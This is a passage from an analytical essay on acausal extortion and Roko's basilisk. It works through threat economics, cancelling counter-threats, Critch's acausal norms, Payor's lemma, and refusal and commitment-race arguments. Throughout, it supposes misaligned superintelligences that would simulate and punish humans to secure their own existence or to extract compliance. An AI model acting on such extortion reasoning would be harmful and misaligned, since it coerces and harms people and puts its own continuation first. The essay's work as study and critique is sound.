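| The same as the second row, with a larger prize | $100,000 | $500 | $300 | 0.8% |

The third row uses another of Baumann's figures. He gives the target a second button, which destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the target's own. If the target is certain to press it in response to an attack, carrying out the threat costs the threatener $2,500, and the harm to the target rises to $11,000. This lowers the ratio of the target's loss to the threatener's from 20 to 4.4. Baumann suggests that retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. Retaliation gives little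 protection against the basilisk, since a person has no obvious way to retaliate against a superintelligence.

In the last row, compliance is worth $100,000 to the threatener, although it may still cost the target only $1,000. The threatener can then be wrong about 99 targets out of 100 and still make a profit. Gauthier likewise argues that an ordinary threat against someone who will probably refuse can be worth making if success would bring a great benefit and failure only a small loss.

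Sceptics who stress how precisely a threatener would have to model its targets are therefore assuming that it would gain little from compliance relative to the resources needed to carry out its threats. In that case moderate errors would ruin the policy, but if the gain is large, a crude guess about who will comply may be enough. The targets would still have to be able to tell a real threat from a bluff, since otherwise the threatener could gain as much by bluffing, with fewer resources.

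### Finding the right target

The $300 in the example pays for a model of one person, but a threatener may have to examine several people to find one worth threatening. If it models two people for every threat it makes, the break-even accuracy rises to 73%, and if it models three, to 93%. If it models four, the modelling alone costs $1,200, more than the demand, so the policy would lose money even with perfect accuracy.

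An agent in another part of the universe, or in another branch of the quantum multiverse, would have to search for much longer. Nate Soares made this argument in a debate about offers to AI systems. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, it should run many convincing simulations of societies about to build AI. If an AI took over one of these simulated worlds and spared its people, the simulators would give it ten real planets. An AI that took over a real world could not rule out being in such a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare people too.

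Soares objected that the survivors would struggle to work out which AI had killed their counterparts in other branches. One branch might fall to an AI that wants paperclips, another to an AI that wants giant gold obelisks. In the discussion under Matolcsi's proposal, he put this in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the survivors' model of the other party is missing N bits of information, the real one could be any of about 2^N candidates, and the survivors have to divide their resources among all of them. Ten missing bits mean about a thousand candidates, and thirty mean about a billion.

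Soares argued that a distant agent could easily invent a plausible civilization but would struggle to identify one that really exists. He compared the problem to a gas that was compressed into the corner of a chamber long ago and has since spread out. Writing down a plausible arrangement of the gas particles is easy, but finding one that would return to the corner if the physics ran backwards is extremely difficult, because hardly any of the plausible arrangements would.

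The same arithmetic applies to an extortionist. At $300 per model, ten missing bits would raise the modelling cost per real target to more than $300,000.

Matolcsi replied that the simulators do not need to identify the real AI, because an AI in a simulation and a quite different AI in the real world would both give up a planet for the chance of getting ten, as long as neither could tell which of them was in the simulation. Soares thought that the real AI should be very confident that it was real, because the simulators could run only a few of an enormous number of possible simulations. Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as uncertain about which real worlds are likely, so the two uncertainties balance. Neither persuaded the other, and they discussed betting $100 on the verdict of outside judges.

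If Matolcsi is right, an extortionist might also avoid the search by simulating plausible targets and mistreating those that refuse. (Matolcsi opposes using threats in this way.) The extortionist would still have to run enough simulations for a real target to seriously consider that it might be simulated, and the target would still have to guess what the extortionist wanted.

The effort of searching for targets (S) protects people least when the threatener is a future AI on their own planet. Horosphere suggests that such an AI could scan the internet for people who had thought about the basilisk and defied it. It might also simulate roughly average human minds having the same thoughts, or whole classes of people with similar views. Scanning requires only records, and a rough model of a group may predict fairly well how many of its members would give in. S would be lower still if, as Critch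 argues, agents can often reason about each other through short proofs without running simulations.

Punishing a person may require a much better model of them than predicting their choice does. To harm someone who died before it existed, an AI would have to create some kind of copy of them, and the person would have to care what happened to that copy. A rough average of human minds would probably not be enough. Much of the resources needed for simulation may therefore belong to K, which the AI uses only after a refusal.

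### What one person can supply

One person can do very little to affect whether or when a superintelligence comes into existence, so B seems tiny. But it may still be much larger than what the AI would lose by carrying out the threat.

Suppose that one person's help raises the chance that a particular AI will exist by one in a trillion, and that the AI values its existence as much as the energy of 100 billion stars. That help is worth the energy of a tenth of a star to the AI. Simulating and punishing one person would almost certainly take far less energy. The small size of the contribution is a stronger reason to doubt a threat from an AI with modest aims, because such an AI would gain little from a slightly higher chance of controlling a galaxy.

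The calculation also assumes that the person's help favours this AI over its rivals. If nobody can tell which AI a donation or piece of research would favour, the expected benefit could be much less than one in a trillion, or even negative.

### Cheaper kinds of threat

A threatener that can reach its targets has little reason to rely on punishments they can neither see nor verify, because it has simpler ways to frighten them. A president would probably ignore a threat to make 10^50 simulated beings suffer unless the government gave in, but would take a threat against a family member or an identifiable citizen more seriously. An AI that exists at the same time as its targets could threaten their relatives, careers or bodies. It could also carry out part of the threat, which Baumann lists as one way to demonstrate commitment.

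This objection does not apply to agents that have no causal contact with their targets. An AI in 2040 cannot send a message to 2026, and neither can an agent send one to a target that its signals will never reach. Such agents can only threaten acausally or make no threat, so they need only compare B with what they would give up by making the acausal threat. The objection still suggests that acausal extortion would be useful mainly for getting things that ordinary threats cannot, such as an AI's own earlier creation or a change in how agents use resources in a region it will never reach.

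### Random punishment and abundant computing power

A threatener might also use fewer resources by punishing only some refusals. Horosphere suggests that an AI could adopt a policy of punishing people only in universes with some improbable, randomly distributed property. On Horosphere's view, the resources needed for punishment would deter the AI only if it valued them more than the increase in the share of possible worlds in which it exists.

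The threatener can leave some refusals unpunished, but it must punish enough of them that the target still prefers to pay. In the example with the button, paying has to lower the target's chance of ruin by more than ten percentage points, so the owner must punish slightly more than 10% of refusals. Punishing only that share lowers the owner's average cost per refusal from $500 to a little over $50. If modelling is free, the break-even accuracy falls from 33% to about 5%. If modelling costs $300, it falls only from 53% to about 33%, because the owner still has to model everyone it threatens.

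If the threatened harm is a million times worse than complying, punishing slightly more than one refusal in a million could be enough to deter people from refusing. The objection that punishment uses too many resources is therefore weak against stories like Roko's, which stipulate an enormous harm. However, a worse punishment may also use more resources. An AI that makes a simulated punishment twice as long to punish half as many people saves little or no computation. Random punishment saves a lot only when making the harm more severe takes fewer resources than inflicting it more often.

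Most of the resources still required are computational, and these may be plentiful in other universes. Wei Dai thinks there are probably universes with vastly more computing resources than ours, which is one reason he now expects more simulations containing him than he did in 2010. He calls this his best guess and agrees that the subject is very hard to reason about. His point is about simulations in general, but it also bears on extortion, because an agent in such a universe could manage values of S and K that would be impractical here.

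Greater computing power helps more with simulating a known target than with finding an unknown one. An agent with a trillion times as much could run a trillion times as many simulations, but in Soares's search this makes up for only about forty missing bits, because each missing bit doubles the number of candidates. Such an agent may also have less to gain, since a person on Earth can offer it only some influence over a universe that is poor by its standards. Unless it particularly cares what happens here, it could probably achieve more by using the computing power for its own projects.

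## The argument that opposed threats cancel or are suppressed

Even if a threatener could exist, could see its targets clearly and would profit from punishing them, there may be many other possible threateners. Sceptics draw two arguments from this. The first is that a person who cannot tell what all these agents want has no reason to obey any of them, because for every threat to punish an act there may be another to punish not doing it. The second is that powerful agents would have reasons to stop one another from making threats.

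The cancellation argument relies on the target's ignorance, so it applies best to people alive today. The suppression argument requires agents that understand one another well, such as advanced AI systems, and it helps humans only if those agents extend the protection to them.

### Threats in every direction

The cancellation argument comes from an old objection to Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is the best bet because the possible reward is infinite. As Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* explains, there are many possible gods, and some might punish belief in the wrong one. The wager therefore does not show which religion to bet on.

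The LessWrong version of the argument replaces the gods with AI systems. In the thread that Horosphere started, the user interstice argued that nobody has any idea what future extortionists would want. Even if AI A will torture anyone who did not help create it, there might also be an AI B that hates A and will torture anyone who did. Another respondent added an AI that punishes people for wasting time on such questions, and one that rewards them for it with coupons for free ice cream.

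Interstice also thought that this ignorance would make threats pointless, because a target who does not know what the threatener wants cannot supply it.

### How closely the threats have to balance

The target should comply only if (p − q) × H is greater than c. A's threat adds to p, the chance of punishment after refusing, and B's adds to q, the chance of punishment after complying. Suppose there is one chance in a million that A exists and would punish her for refusing, and nine chances in ten million that B exists and would punish her for complying. The harm H is 10 million and the cost of complying c is 2, in the same units. Then

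(0.000001 − 0.0000009) × 10,000,000 = 1.

Complying reduces her expected harm by 1 but costs 2, so she should refuse. If B's chance falls to five in ten million and everything else stays the same,

(0.000001 − 0.0000005) × 10,000,000 = 5.

Complying is now better than refusing. The threats oppose each other in both cases, but in the second they are too unequal to cancel. For refusing to be at least as good as complying, B must be at least 80% as likely as A, which means a probability of at least eight in ten million.

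The larger the harm, the closer the balance has to be:

| Harm threatened (H) | Expected harm from A alone | How likely B must be, relative to A, for refusing to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | B is not needed |
| 10 million | 10 | 80% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 99.9998% |

If B is more likely than A, refusing is the better choice however large the harm. But if A is even slightly more likely, a large enough harm makes complying better. The harms in stories like Roko's are assumed to be enormous, so a sceptic who relies on cancellation alone must show that the threats balance almost exactly, or that the balance favours refusing.

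Guesses about the gap between p and q differ enormously. Horosphere thought responding to the basilisk would change the chance of something significant happening by more than one in a thousand. One respondent's best guess was about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. If the harm is 10 million, complying is worth more than 10,000 on Horosphere's figure and about 0.001 on the respondent's.

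### Not knowing which threat is likelier

Not knowing which of two opposed threats is likelier is different from having evidence that they are equally likely. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads has good evidence that it is fair. Someone who has just borrowed a coin from a magician may also put the chance of heads at 50%, but only because they have no reason to favour either side. Neither would pay to enter an even-odds bet on heads. But a small hint of a bias towards heads should change the second person's mind much more easily than the first's.

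Most targets of acausal extortion are in the magician's position. Suppose that A's chance is still one in a million, while the target knows so little about B that she considers 0.5 in a million and 1.5 in a million equally plausible. These average to one in a million, so the gap is zero and she refuses. She then hears an argument that favours the lower figure. If H is 10 million, complying becomes worthwhile only once she is more than 70% confident in that figure. If H is 10 billion, she needs to be only more than 50.02% confident.

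If we assume that opposed threats cancel only because we don't know which side outweighs the other, even a weak argument for one side can upset that assumption when the stakes are high. A sceptic can reply that the other side probably has equally good arguments that nobody has thought of yet. That may well be true, but it is also a guess that the two sides balance.

Critch makes a similar point about a different question in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), where he discusses whether a vast population could split exactly evenly over a moral judgement. He writes that having reasonable arguments on both sides is not much of an argument for a tie, and that anyone who believes there is a tie should ask whether they are measuring precisely enough to distinguish 50% from 50.1%.

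The target might instead decline to assign B a number. The gap could then be positive or negative, so the rule gives no answer. This does not show that the gap is zero, though it may be a good reason not to let such calculations guide decisions. The same may be true in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger demands money by making an absurdly large promise or threat.

Large numbers of threats come close to cancelling only if possible threateners have no systematic tendency to favour one act, because adding threats shrinks only the random imbalance as a share of the total. If there were 10,000 equally weighty threats and each had an independent, even chance of favouring either act, the surplus on one side would typically be around 100 threats, or 1% of the total. With 25 million threats, it would be around 0.02%. But if 51% of threats tend to favour one act, a surplus of about 2% remains however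 many threats there are.

### What could tip the balance

Horosphere thinks they do, because an AI with almost any goal would rather exist than not. In *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong discussion of the same objection, a commenter pointed out that future AIs will not be minds picked at random. The argument therefore has to concern the AIs that are likely to arise.

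The chess comparison that Horosphere offered in reply to interstice does show that ignorance of details is compatible with some knowledge of preferences.

However, the wish to exist upsets the balance less than Horosphere suggests, because B also wants to exist. Interstice pointed out that making one AI more likely makes another less likely. Horosphere argued that exact opposites are rare, so an AI that wants to cover the universe with spherical water planets is unlikely to face one with the reverse goal. But B only needs to be competing with A for the same future, even if their goals are not opposites.

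Horosphere then suggested that an AI might regard a slightly different version of itself as the same being. Interstice replied that someone who could only alter the AI slightly would then have nothing to offer it. Horosphere said that the AI might still care about tiny changes in its chance of controlling a universe. Interstice answered that whichever rival lost by the change would care too, and remarked that they were repeating the same arguments.

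Interstice's argument is stronger where a person's help would favour one AI over another. Its advantage is less clear for acts that make superintelligence of any kind more likely, which Horosphere thinks most of the possible AIs would welcome. These acts would also disadvantage some AIs, including those that might have emerged from a slower and more careful process. Interstice thought that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group, because failed attempts to give AIs those values would produce AIs with many different values. But an AI with roughly human values would presumably not torture people for having helped a rival, so it would not make the opposing threat.

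The opposing incentive might instead be a reward for refusing, which counts against compliance just as a punishment for complying does. Interstice suggested that most simulated copies of a person may be in simulations run by beings who like humans, since extortionists would have better uses for their computing power. Nobody has shown how large these rewards would be.

Horosphere's other main reply is that the familiar basilisk is a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. In Critch's example, two people who agreed to meet in Paris without settling a time or place both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Far more people have heard of an AI that punishes those who did not help it than of one that punishes those who did. More people might therefore comply with the well-known threat, which would give an AI more reason to adopt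 it.

Interstice replied that what stands out to "largely clueless humans" has very little effect on which AI comes to exist. Horosphere agreed, but thought it might still affect what an AI chooses to do.

The focal-point reply addresses one of the target's problems, knowing what the threatener wants. It also gives a reason why A's threat might outweigh B's, since B gains nothing from a threat that nobody thinks of. But an AI can bluff with a famous threat as easily as with an obscure one. And the usual response to the basilisk on LessWrong is to ignore it, so people trying to do what others do could settle on that instead.

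Giving in could itself change the balance. Interstice compared it to paying the Danegeld, the tribute medieval English rulers used to buy off Viking raiders, because complying with the agents most inclined to extort gives others a reason to make threats of their own. In the example, complying was worth 5 to the target when B's chance was five in ten million. If her readiness to comply raises that chance to nine in ten million, complying is worth only 1, and she should refuse. A refusal policy relies on a similar effect, since it also changes which threats are worth making.

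No one knows how large this effect would be. The new threateners would also have to model the target, make their demands recognizable and gain by carrying out their threats. If those conditions are as hard to meet as other sceptics argue, they weaken the counter-threats as well as the original threat.

### Critch's acausal normalcy

The suppression argument starts from what threateners know about one another. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch recommends replacing nested simulations with short arguments and no longer fixating on a single trading partner. A civilization would do better to work out what many others value and produce that, because all of them might then reward it. It would also have some influence on what the others accept, and could refuse certain kinds of trade, as a country does when it joins an embargo.

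Critch expects the resulting norms to be fairly familiar, and thinks moral philosophers have been looking for something like them. His main candidates concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and civilizations with no causal contact with us should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

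Extortion would clearly violate such norms, since it uses harm to get around the target's consent. Interstice suggested that agents might also agree to prohibit it because it wastes things that somebody values. When the owner of the button punishes a refusal, the two people together lose $10,500 and nobody gains anything.

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* develops the idea through a thought experiment. Imagine asking a huge variety of civilizations whether stealing is good or bad. They cannot communicate, and each is trying to give the most common answer. Critch reasons as follows:

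1. A civilization whose members steal from one another has to spend heavily on guarding things, so a norm against stealing helps it survive and grow.
2. The same is true of groups of civilizations, and of groups of those groups.
3. The case for "stealing is good" is much harder to make and depends on contrived circumstances.
4. Very different minds can notice this asymmetry and expect others to notice it, so they settle on "bad".

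Critch applies the same reasoning to one civilization threatening another with lethal force to take its resources, and is "pretty sure" that the answer is again "bad". But he distinguishes recognizing a norm from following it. A civilization could answer "bad" and still make threats.

### What Payor's lemma contributes

Agents that cannot communicate also need a way to commit to a norm. If each waits to learn whether the others will follow it, nobody may ever start. Payor's lemma, whose six-line proof appeared earlier, shows that this need not happen.

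Critch restates the lemma without symbols in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. Here a group is trustworthy if verifying that it will cooperate would lead it to cooperate. The lemma is that a group does cooperate if verifying its own trustworthiness would lead it to cooperate. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2026 post by Abram Demski, compared this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others sign. Signing is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project is funded.

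In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch uses the lemma to prove that a group of suitably designed agents will cooperate. He estimates that his proofs are about three times as efficient, in length and complexity, as earlier ones that relied on Löb's theorem, a related result in logic.

These results assume that the agents can prove things about one another, but real agents would often have only probabilistic beliefs. Demski notes that cooperation through Löb's theorem is very fragile, because a small difference in the strength of the agents' proof systems can prevent it. Payor's lemma looks easier to extend to uncertain agents, but Demski had not yet found a way to turn it into a general method for making decisions. Critch's version applies to a game in which everyone already knows what counts as cooperating. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* on LessWrong doubted that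 such proofs are the right model of acausal trade, partly because searching for them is intractable, but expected cooperation to have some other mathematical justification.

The lemma also applies whatever the group agrees to do, whether that is extorting no one or punishing humans who refuse to help. It therefore supports Critch's claim that distant agents could hold to a shared norm without simulating one another, but not his claim that this norm would forbid extortion, which rests on his informal arguments about boundaries and growth.

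### How a norm could deter threats

If such a norm existed, it could deter threats in a way that retaliation by the target cannot. A target retaliates only after the threatener has punished it, so retaliation does not reduce the profit from threats that succeed. Other agents can penalize a threatener for making a threat, whether or not it succeeds. In the example with the button and free modelling, the owner breaks even by judging one target in three correctly. If other people fined the owner $400 for every threat, the break-even accuracy would rise to 60%. With a fine of $1,000, the owner could not profit even with perfect accuracy.

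Horosphere considers a case in which friendly superintelligences impose the penalty. An unfriendly AI that tortures humans might one day meet an AI that sympathizes with evolved life and attacks it for the torture. If the unfriendly AI expects to lose a millionth of its territory this way, its threats are worthwhile only if they raise its chance of existing by more than a millionth of what that chance would otherwise be. Suppose that it would have a 1% chance anyway and that each person's help adds one in a trillion, as in the earlier example. More than 10,000 people would then have to comply, which is a real obstacle for a threat aimed at a few anxious readers but not for one that influences a whole population.

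Horosphere thinks an AI could plausibly clear this hurdle, and that the loss is probably far smaller than a millionth. If unfriendly superintelligences greatly outnumber friendly ones, the unfriendly ones could combine to crush the friendly ones. Superintelligences might also be too far apart to ever meet, in which case they could penalize one another only acausally.

Acausal penalties face the same difficulties as acausal threats. The enforcer has to work out who is extorting whom and needs a reason to spend resources on punishing the extortionist, who in turn has to be able to tell that the enforcer would do so. A sceptic therefore cannot argue both that no agent could ever make an acausal threat credible and that acausal penalties will deter such threats. But a sceptic can consistently hold that humans know too little to be worth threatening, while superintelligences know enough about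 one another to enforce norms.

### Threateners who cooperate

Horosphere objects to both arguments on the grounds that any agents capable of agreeing on a norm against extortion might also be capable of agreeing to extort. Much of the appeal of logical decision theories is that they solve coordination problems well, so it would be odd if rival threateners could not use them to coordinate. They might agree to punish only people who help none of them, and then their threats would no longer cancel.

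Interstice saw no reason to expect such an alliance, since AIs without human values probably differ from one another as much as they differ from AIs with human values. A sizeable group might also care about the welfare of all beings.

Wei Dai raised a related doubt in a comment on *Acausal normalcy*. He asked why civilizations would settle on norms rather than each work out its ultimate values and then merge them with everyone else's. He added that most participants might be unaligned AIs that other civilizations had created by accident, which would make their dealings even harder to predict. Critch replied that merging values also requires norms, partly because an agent could exaggerate its preferences to get more out of the merger. This answers the question about merging but not whose interests the norms would serve if most participants were unaligned AIs.

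*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses game theory to examine a similar problem, in which agents across a very large universe cooperate because their decisions are correlated. A compromise among some of these agents can leave others worse off, which may prevent them all from forming a single coalition. Critch therefore cannot assume a universal agreement, nor can Horosphere assume a stable alliance of threateners, since some of its members might do better by leaving.

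A ban on extortion seems simpler to agree on than an agreement to extort, because threateners would also have to settle which acts to punish and who would use resources to carry out the punishment. But simplicity is only a modest advantage, and nobody has modelled competition between the two kinds of agreement.

### Whether the norms would protect humans

Even a stable norm might protect only those who can help make it. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* asked why other civilizations would treat humans well when humans can contribute so little. The LessWrong reviewer similarly worried that the usual reason for being nice to others, that they will be nice in return, matters less to agents with little to fear from anyone. Humans might also not be advanced enough to qualify for good treatment, or might already have forfeited it by how they treat animals.

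Horosphere compares humans' position relative to superintelligences with animals' position relative to humans. People recognize that animals can suffer, but they kill and eat them in large numbers and leave them out of any bargaining, because animals cannot argue their case. Similarly, superintelligences that reason fluently about one another might agree never to extort their equals and still see nothing wrong with extorting humans.

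Weak parties sometimes benefit from rivalry among the strong. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. In the model, humans can move between rival superintelligences, which limits how much any one of them takes. Targets of acausal extortion cannot protect themselves this way, because moving does not put them out of reach of an agent that punishes simulated copies of them.

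Critch answers more directly in a later essay, where he writes that it is bad to irrevocably exclude a class of intelligent systems, such as humans or AIs, from those that others might coordinate with. He deliberately leaves the detailed argument for readers to derive, but it would presumably follow the one about stealing. Mistreating outsiders would then repeat, on a larger scale, behavior that would harm a civilization if its own members did it to one another.

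Several commenters on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* were not convinced. One thought some civilizations would treat stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders as separate questions, and would expect "good" as the answer to the second. Critch disagreed, arguing that groups are themselves members of larger systems. Another commenter said they constantly shut down their AI coding agents and reclaim the resources, and that a civilization organized like this might never see stealing as a moral issue.

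A third was not sure that Critch had given any argument against stealing from civilizations with which there is no causal contact. This objection bears most directly on acausal extortion. Norms against stealing help a group grow because its members have to live with one another. Harming someone in a region that no signal can reach doesn't affect the group's growth, so the argument from growth gives no clear reason to condemn it. Critch replied that he expects the relevant notion of causation to become broad enough that acausal cases need no separate treatment. Critch was then asked whether anything selects for this view among civilizations that survive and grow.

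A superintelligence might also spare humans because it cannot be certain that no greater mind exists, and if it excludes those below it, a greater mind might exclude it for the same reason. Horosphere takes this seriously but thinks that an AI could have good grounds for believing itself to be above every boundary that matters. Critch strongly suspects that the norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

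## The argument that refusing is enough

A target can refuse to give in to threats even if she cannot count on other agents to suppress them. If she will refuse whatever happens, a threatener gains nothing by threatening her and loses K if it carries out the threat. A threatener that models her correctly therefore leaves her alone, and she can still accept any acausal trade that benefits her.

### Accepting trades and ignoring threats

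Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2010 reply to Roko. He called it an "obvious equilibrium" for an agent to take part in every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He wrote that a formal proof would have to wait until his decision theory was better worked out.

Yudkowsky later compared the target of a threat to a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a LessWrong discussion from May 2025, opens with his version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which either player can also press Nuke and lower both players' payoffs by 100. One player could threaten to press it unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect when she does. But nobody has a reason to threaten a rock, because it does the same thing whatever anyone else does. Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since behaving like one is easy. An agent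 benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, but being able to respond to threats only gives others a reason to make them. He makes an exception for opponents who want to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do so.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a threat encourages people to do harm, while striking a bargain does not. In ordinary dealings, other people learn how the target responded. An acausal threatener may never observe the target's response, so a policy of refusing can deter it only if it predicts that the target will refuse.

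Some LessWrong users go further and argue that the target decides whether acausal extortion works. When Horosphere asked for a clear reason not to fear the basilisk, one respondent wrote that there is no objective answer to whether it does, and that "it's a choice you make". People who act on such thoughts create the incentive to extort them. Horosphere asked whether people always have that choice. Another respondent thought that few people would make themselves targets for no good reason, but conceded that this might not protect somebody neurotically committed to being one.

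### Threateners who do not respond

The argument assumes that the threatener's policy responds to the target's policy. But an agent might punish refusals because of a mistake or a quirk in how it evolved or learned. Refusing does not deter such an agent, and the target suffers the full harm.

Suppose that a target faces N possible threateners who respond to her policy and M who do not. Each demands something that costs her c, threatens a harm of H, and leaves her alone if she complies. If her policy is to comply, all of them threaten her and she loses (N + M) × c. If her policy is to refuse, the N responsive threateners never threaten her, but the other M punish her, and she loses M × H. Refusing is better only if

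N × c > M × (H − c).

With N = 100, M = 1 and c = 1, she loses 101 if she complies and H if she refuses. She should therefore refuse if H is below 101 (say, 50) and comply if it is above 101 (say, 200).

The same condition says that the unresponsive share of threateners, M / (N + M), has to be smaller than c / H. A participant in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma discussion worked through a similar case. Two players who cooperate get 10 each, a player who gives in to an extortionist gets 2, and a nuclear exchange costs each player 100. Some extortionists adopted the strategy deliberately after predicting how the target would respond, while a share x of all counterparties are "natural" extortionists who would behave that way regardless. If the target's policy is to give in, they all extort her and she gets 2. If her policy is to nuke extortionists, the deliberate ones foresee this and cooperate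 instead. She should therefore refuse to give in if

−100x + 10(1 − x) > 2,

which means that x must be below about 7.27%. In the earlier notation, c is 8 and H is 110, and 8 / 110 is the same 7.27%.

The participant did not expect natural extortionists to be nearly that common, which seems reasonable when the harm is about fourteen times the loss from giving in. If the harm is a million times that loss, however, the unresponsive share has to be below one in a million, and nobody has nearly that precise evidence about alien or future minds. A large enough H can therefore overturn the refusal argument, just as it can overturn the cancellation argument.

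Another participant asked about a threatener that expects most of its targets to give in and accepts an occasional nuclear war with a rock, which cannot give in. The threatener chose this policy by calculation, but one target's refusal may not change it. If the owner of the button threatens 1,000 people whom it cannot tell apart and 400 of them pay, it still makes a profit, and it has no reason to stop until fewer than a third pay. A logical decision theorist can count everyone who decides by the same procedure as she does, but they may be too few to bring the share who pay below a third.

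An extorter would do better if it could tell who would give in and who would refuse. A participant in the same discussion described a "Prudent Extorter", which extorts only those who are vulnerable and cooperates with anyone else who will cooperate in return. Refusing protects people well against such an agent. But the agent has to predict individuals accurately, and the argument from ignorance is strongest when neither side can model the other. A sceptic who says that a future AI will know too little about individuals to predict their choices cannot also assume that it will spare those who would refuse.

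In Roko's scenario, M looks small compared with N because the target infers that the AI would punish people to make them give in, and a threatener with that motive would respond to a general refusal. She needs some other reason to expect an unresponsive threatener, such as the variety of possible minds. That reason gives her little idea of what the agent would want from her, though it doesn't show that the unresponsive share is below one in a million.

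### Giving in some of the time

The person who started the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma discussion later pointed to a compromise in which the target sometimes gives in to a probable extortionist, but rarely enough that the extortionist would have done better by cooperating.

As before, the owner of the button breaks even if one target in three complies. The target can comply just under a third of the time without making it worthwhile to threaten her, and she suffers less from threateners who ignore her policy than if she always refused. If the 101 threateners in the earlier example also gained twice as much from compliance as they lost by punishing, this policy would be better than always complying for harms up to about 151, rather than the limit of 101 for always refusing.

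The compromise helps much less against a superintelligence that loses almost nothing by punishing people. The highest safe probability of giving in is K / (B + K), which was only about one in 10,000 in the earlier example, where K was 0.01. The target would also have to know B and K, but a target of acausal extortion can only guess them. Under the proposal, someone who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should simply refuse.

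### When neither side responds

A threatener may also have a strategic reason not to respond to a target's refusal. Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between advanced AI systems, develops this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He builds on the problem of commitment races, which Kokotajlo (2019) describes in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. Kokotajlo argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences may want to commit themselves as early as possible, and warns that committing too soon can sometimes be disastrous. The baron who threatened to reveal his affair won because the countess took his tactic as fixed, but he would have kept quiet if he had taken her refusal as fixed.

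DiGiovanni is responding to a popular proposal for bargaining: commit to a fair demand, and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. For example, if a proposer dividing $10 offers the other player only $4, the other player accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer half. A policy of refusing threats relies on similar reasoning, since it is supposed to make the threatener's best choice the one the target wants.

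DiGiovanni argues that the proposal solves the whole problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the fair policy, or if the other side chooses its policy as the best response to yours. He finds neither assumption plausible.

If agents have to commit before they can communicate, each would have to arrive at the fair policy independently. DiGiovanni thinks this would require nearly all of them to use the same decision procedure and to reason that their own choice settles what the others choose. But two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model a situation, which evidence they notice and how they approximate ideal reasoning. Which bargaining method works best also depends on whom an agent meets, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. They may also face these decisions before they are especially good at making them.

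The target also cannot assume that the threatener will adapt to her policy. As DiGiovanni writes, "After all, you aren't choosing your policy as a function of theirs". The target ignores the threatener's policy because responding to it would let the threatener exploit her. The threatener may ignore her refusal for the same reason, expecting that many agents will comply as long as its demand is unconditional.

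Updateless decision theory does not remove this difficulty. If both agents avoid using information that would weaken their bargaining position, each chooses without taking the other's demand into account. DiGiovanni says they are then basically back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 5 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. Driving on is then the better choice for a driver who is more than 95% sure that the other will swerve. If both are that sure, they crash, even though each made the best choice given their beliefs.

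Something similar can happen with the button. The owner should threaten if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the target will pay. The target should refuse if she thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the owner will threaten regardless of her policy. If the owner's estimate is 40% and the target's is 5%, the owner threatens, the target refuses, and the owner carries out the threat, which costs the owner $500 and the target $10,000. Greater intelligence won't necessarily prevent this, because the two agents can start with different beliefs about each other.

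One commenter on DiGiovanni's post objected that an agent might read its counterpart's source code and see that the counterpart would reject a high demand. DiGiovanni replied that the same reasoning works for an agent committed to a high demand, since its counterpart can read its code too and see that only giving in will avoid a conflict. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion thought that some factors, such as the potential for different targets to cooperate, might favour targets, but that others might favour threateners. In the example with the button, the target has twenty times as much to lose as the owner, which makes holding out riskier for her.

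Yudkowsky has suggested a fallback for agents with different ideas of fairness. Each offers a series of outcomes that are increasingly unfair to itself and worse for the other side, until the two series meet. The result is wasteful but avoids a conflict. DiGiovanni agrees that this would work if both took part, and that neither would gain by demanding more, but he worries that one of them may decline. A misaligned AI called Clippy might be confident that a friendly AI would back down without the procedure, and might not mind a conflict much. Clippy might also fear that the friendly AI would demand more if it knew the procedure would prevent the worst outcome. The friendly AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had declined.

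DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time. He does not expect hawkish demands to be normal, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But he objects to being confident that every capable agent will see things this way, and when H is large, the argument for refusal depends on a high degree of that confidence.

### The rolling boulder

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion about responding to threats raised a puzzle about the advice to treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, and to refuse if nothing is known about its payoffs. If a boulder suddenly rolls towards you while you are driving, you will obviously swerve, and you will also swerve for an animal that is too dumb to model your thoughts. The commenter concluded that agents have an incentive to look like part of nature, or to avoid modelling others in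 any detail, because people who refuse to yield to threats still get out of the way of boulders.

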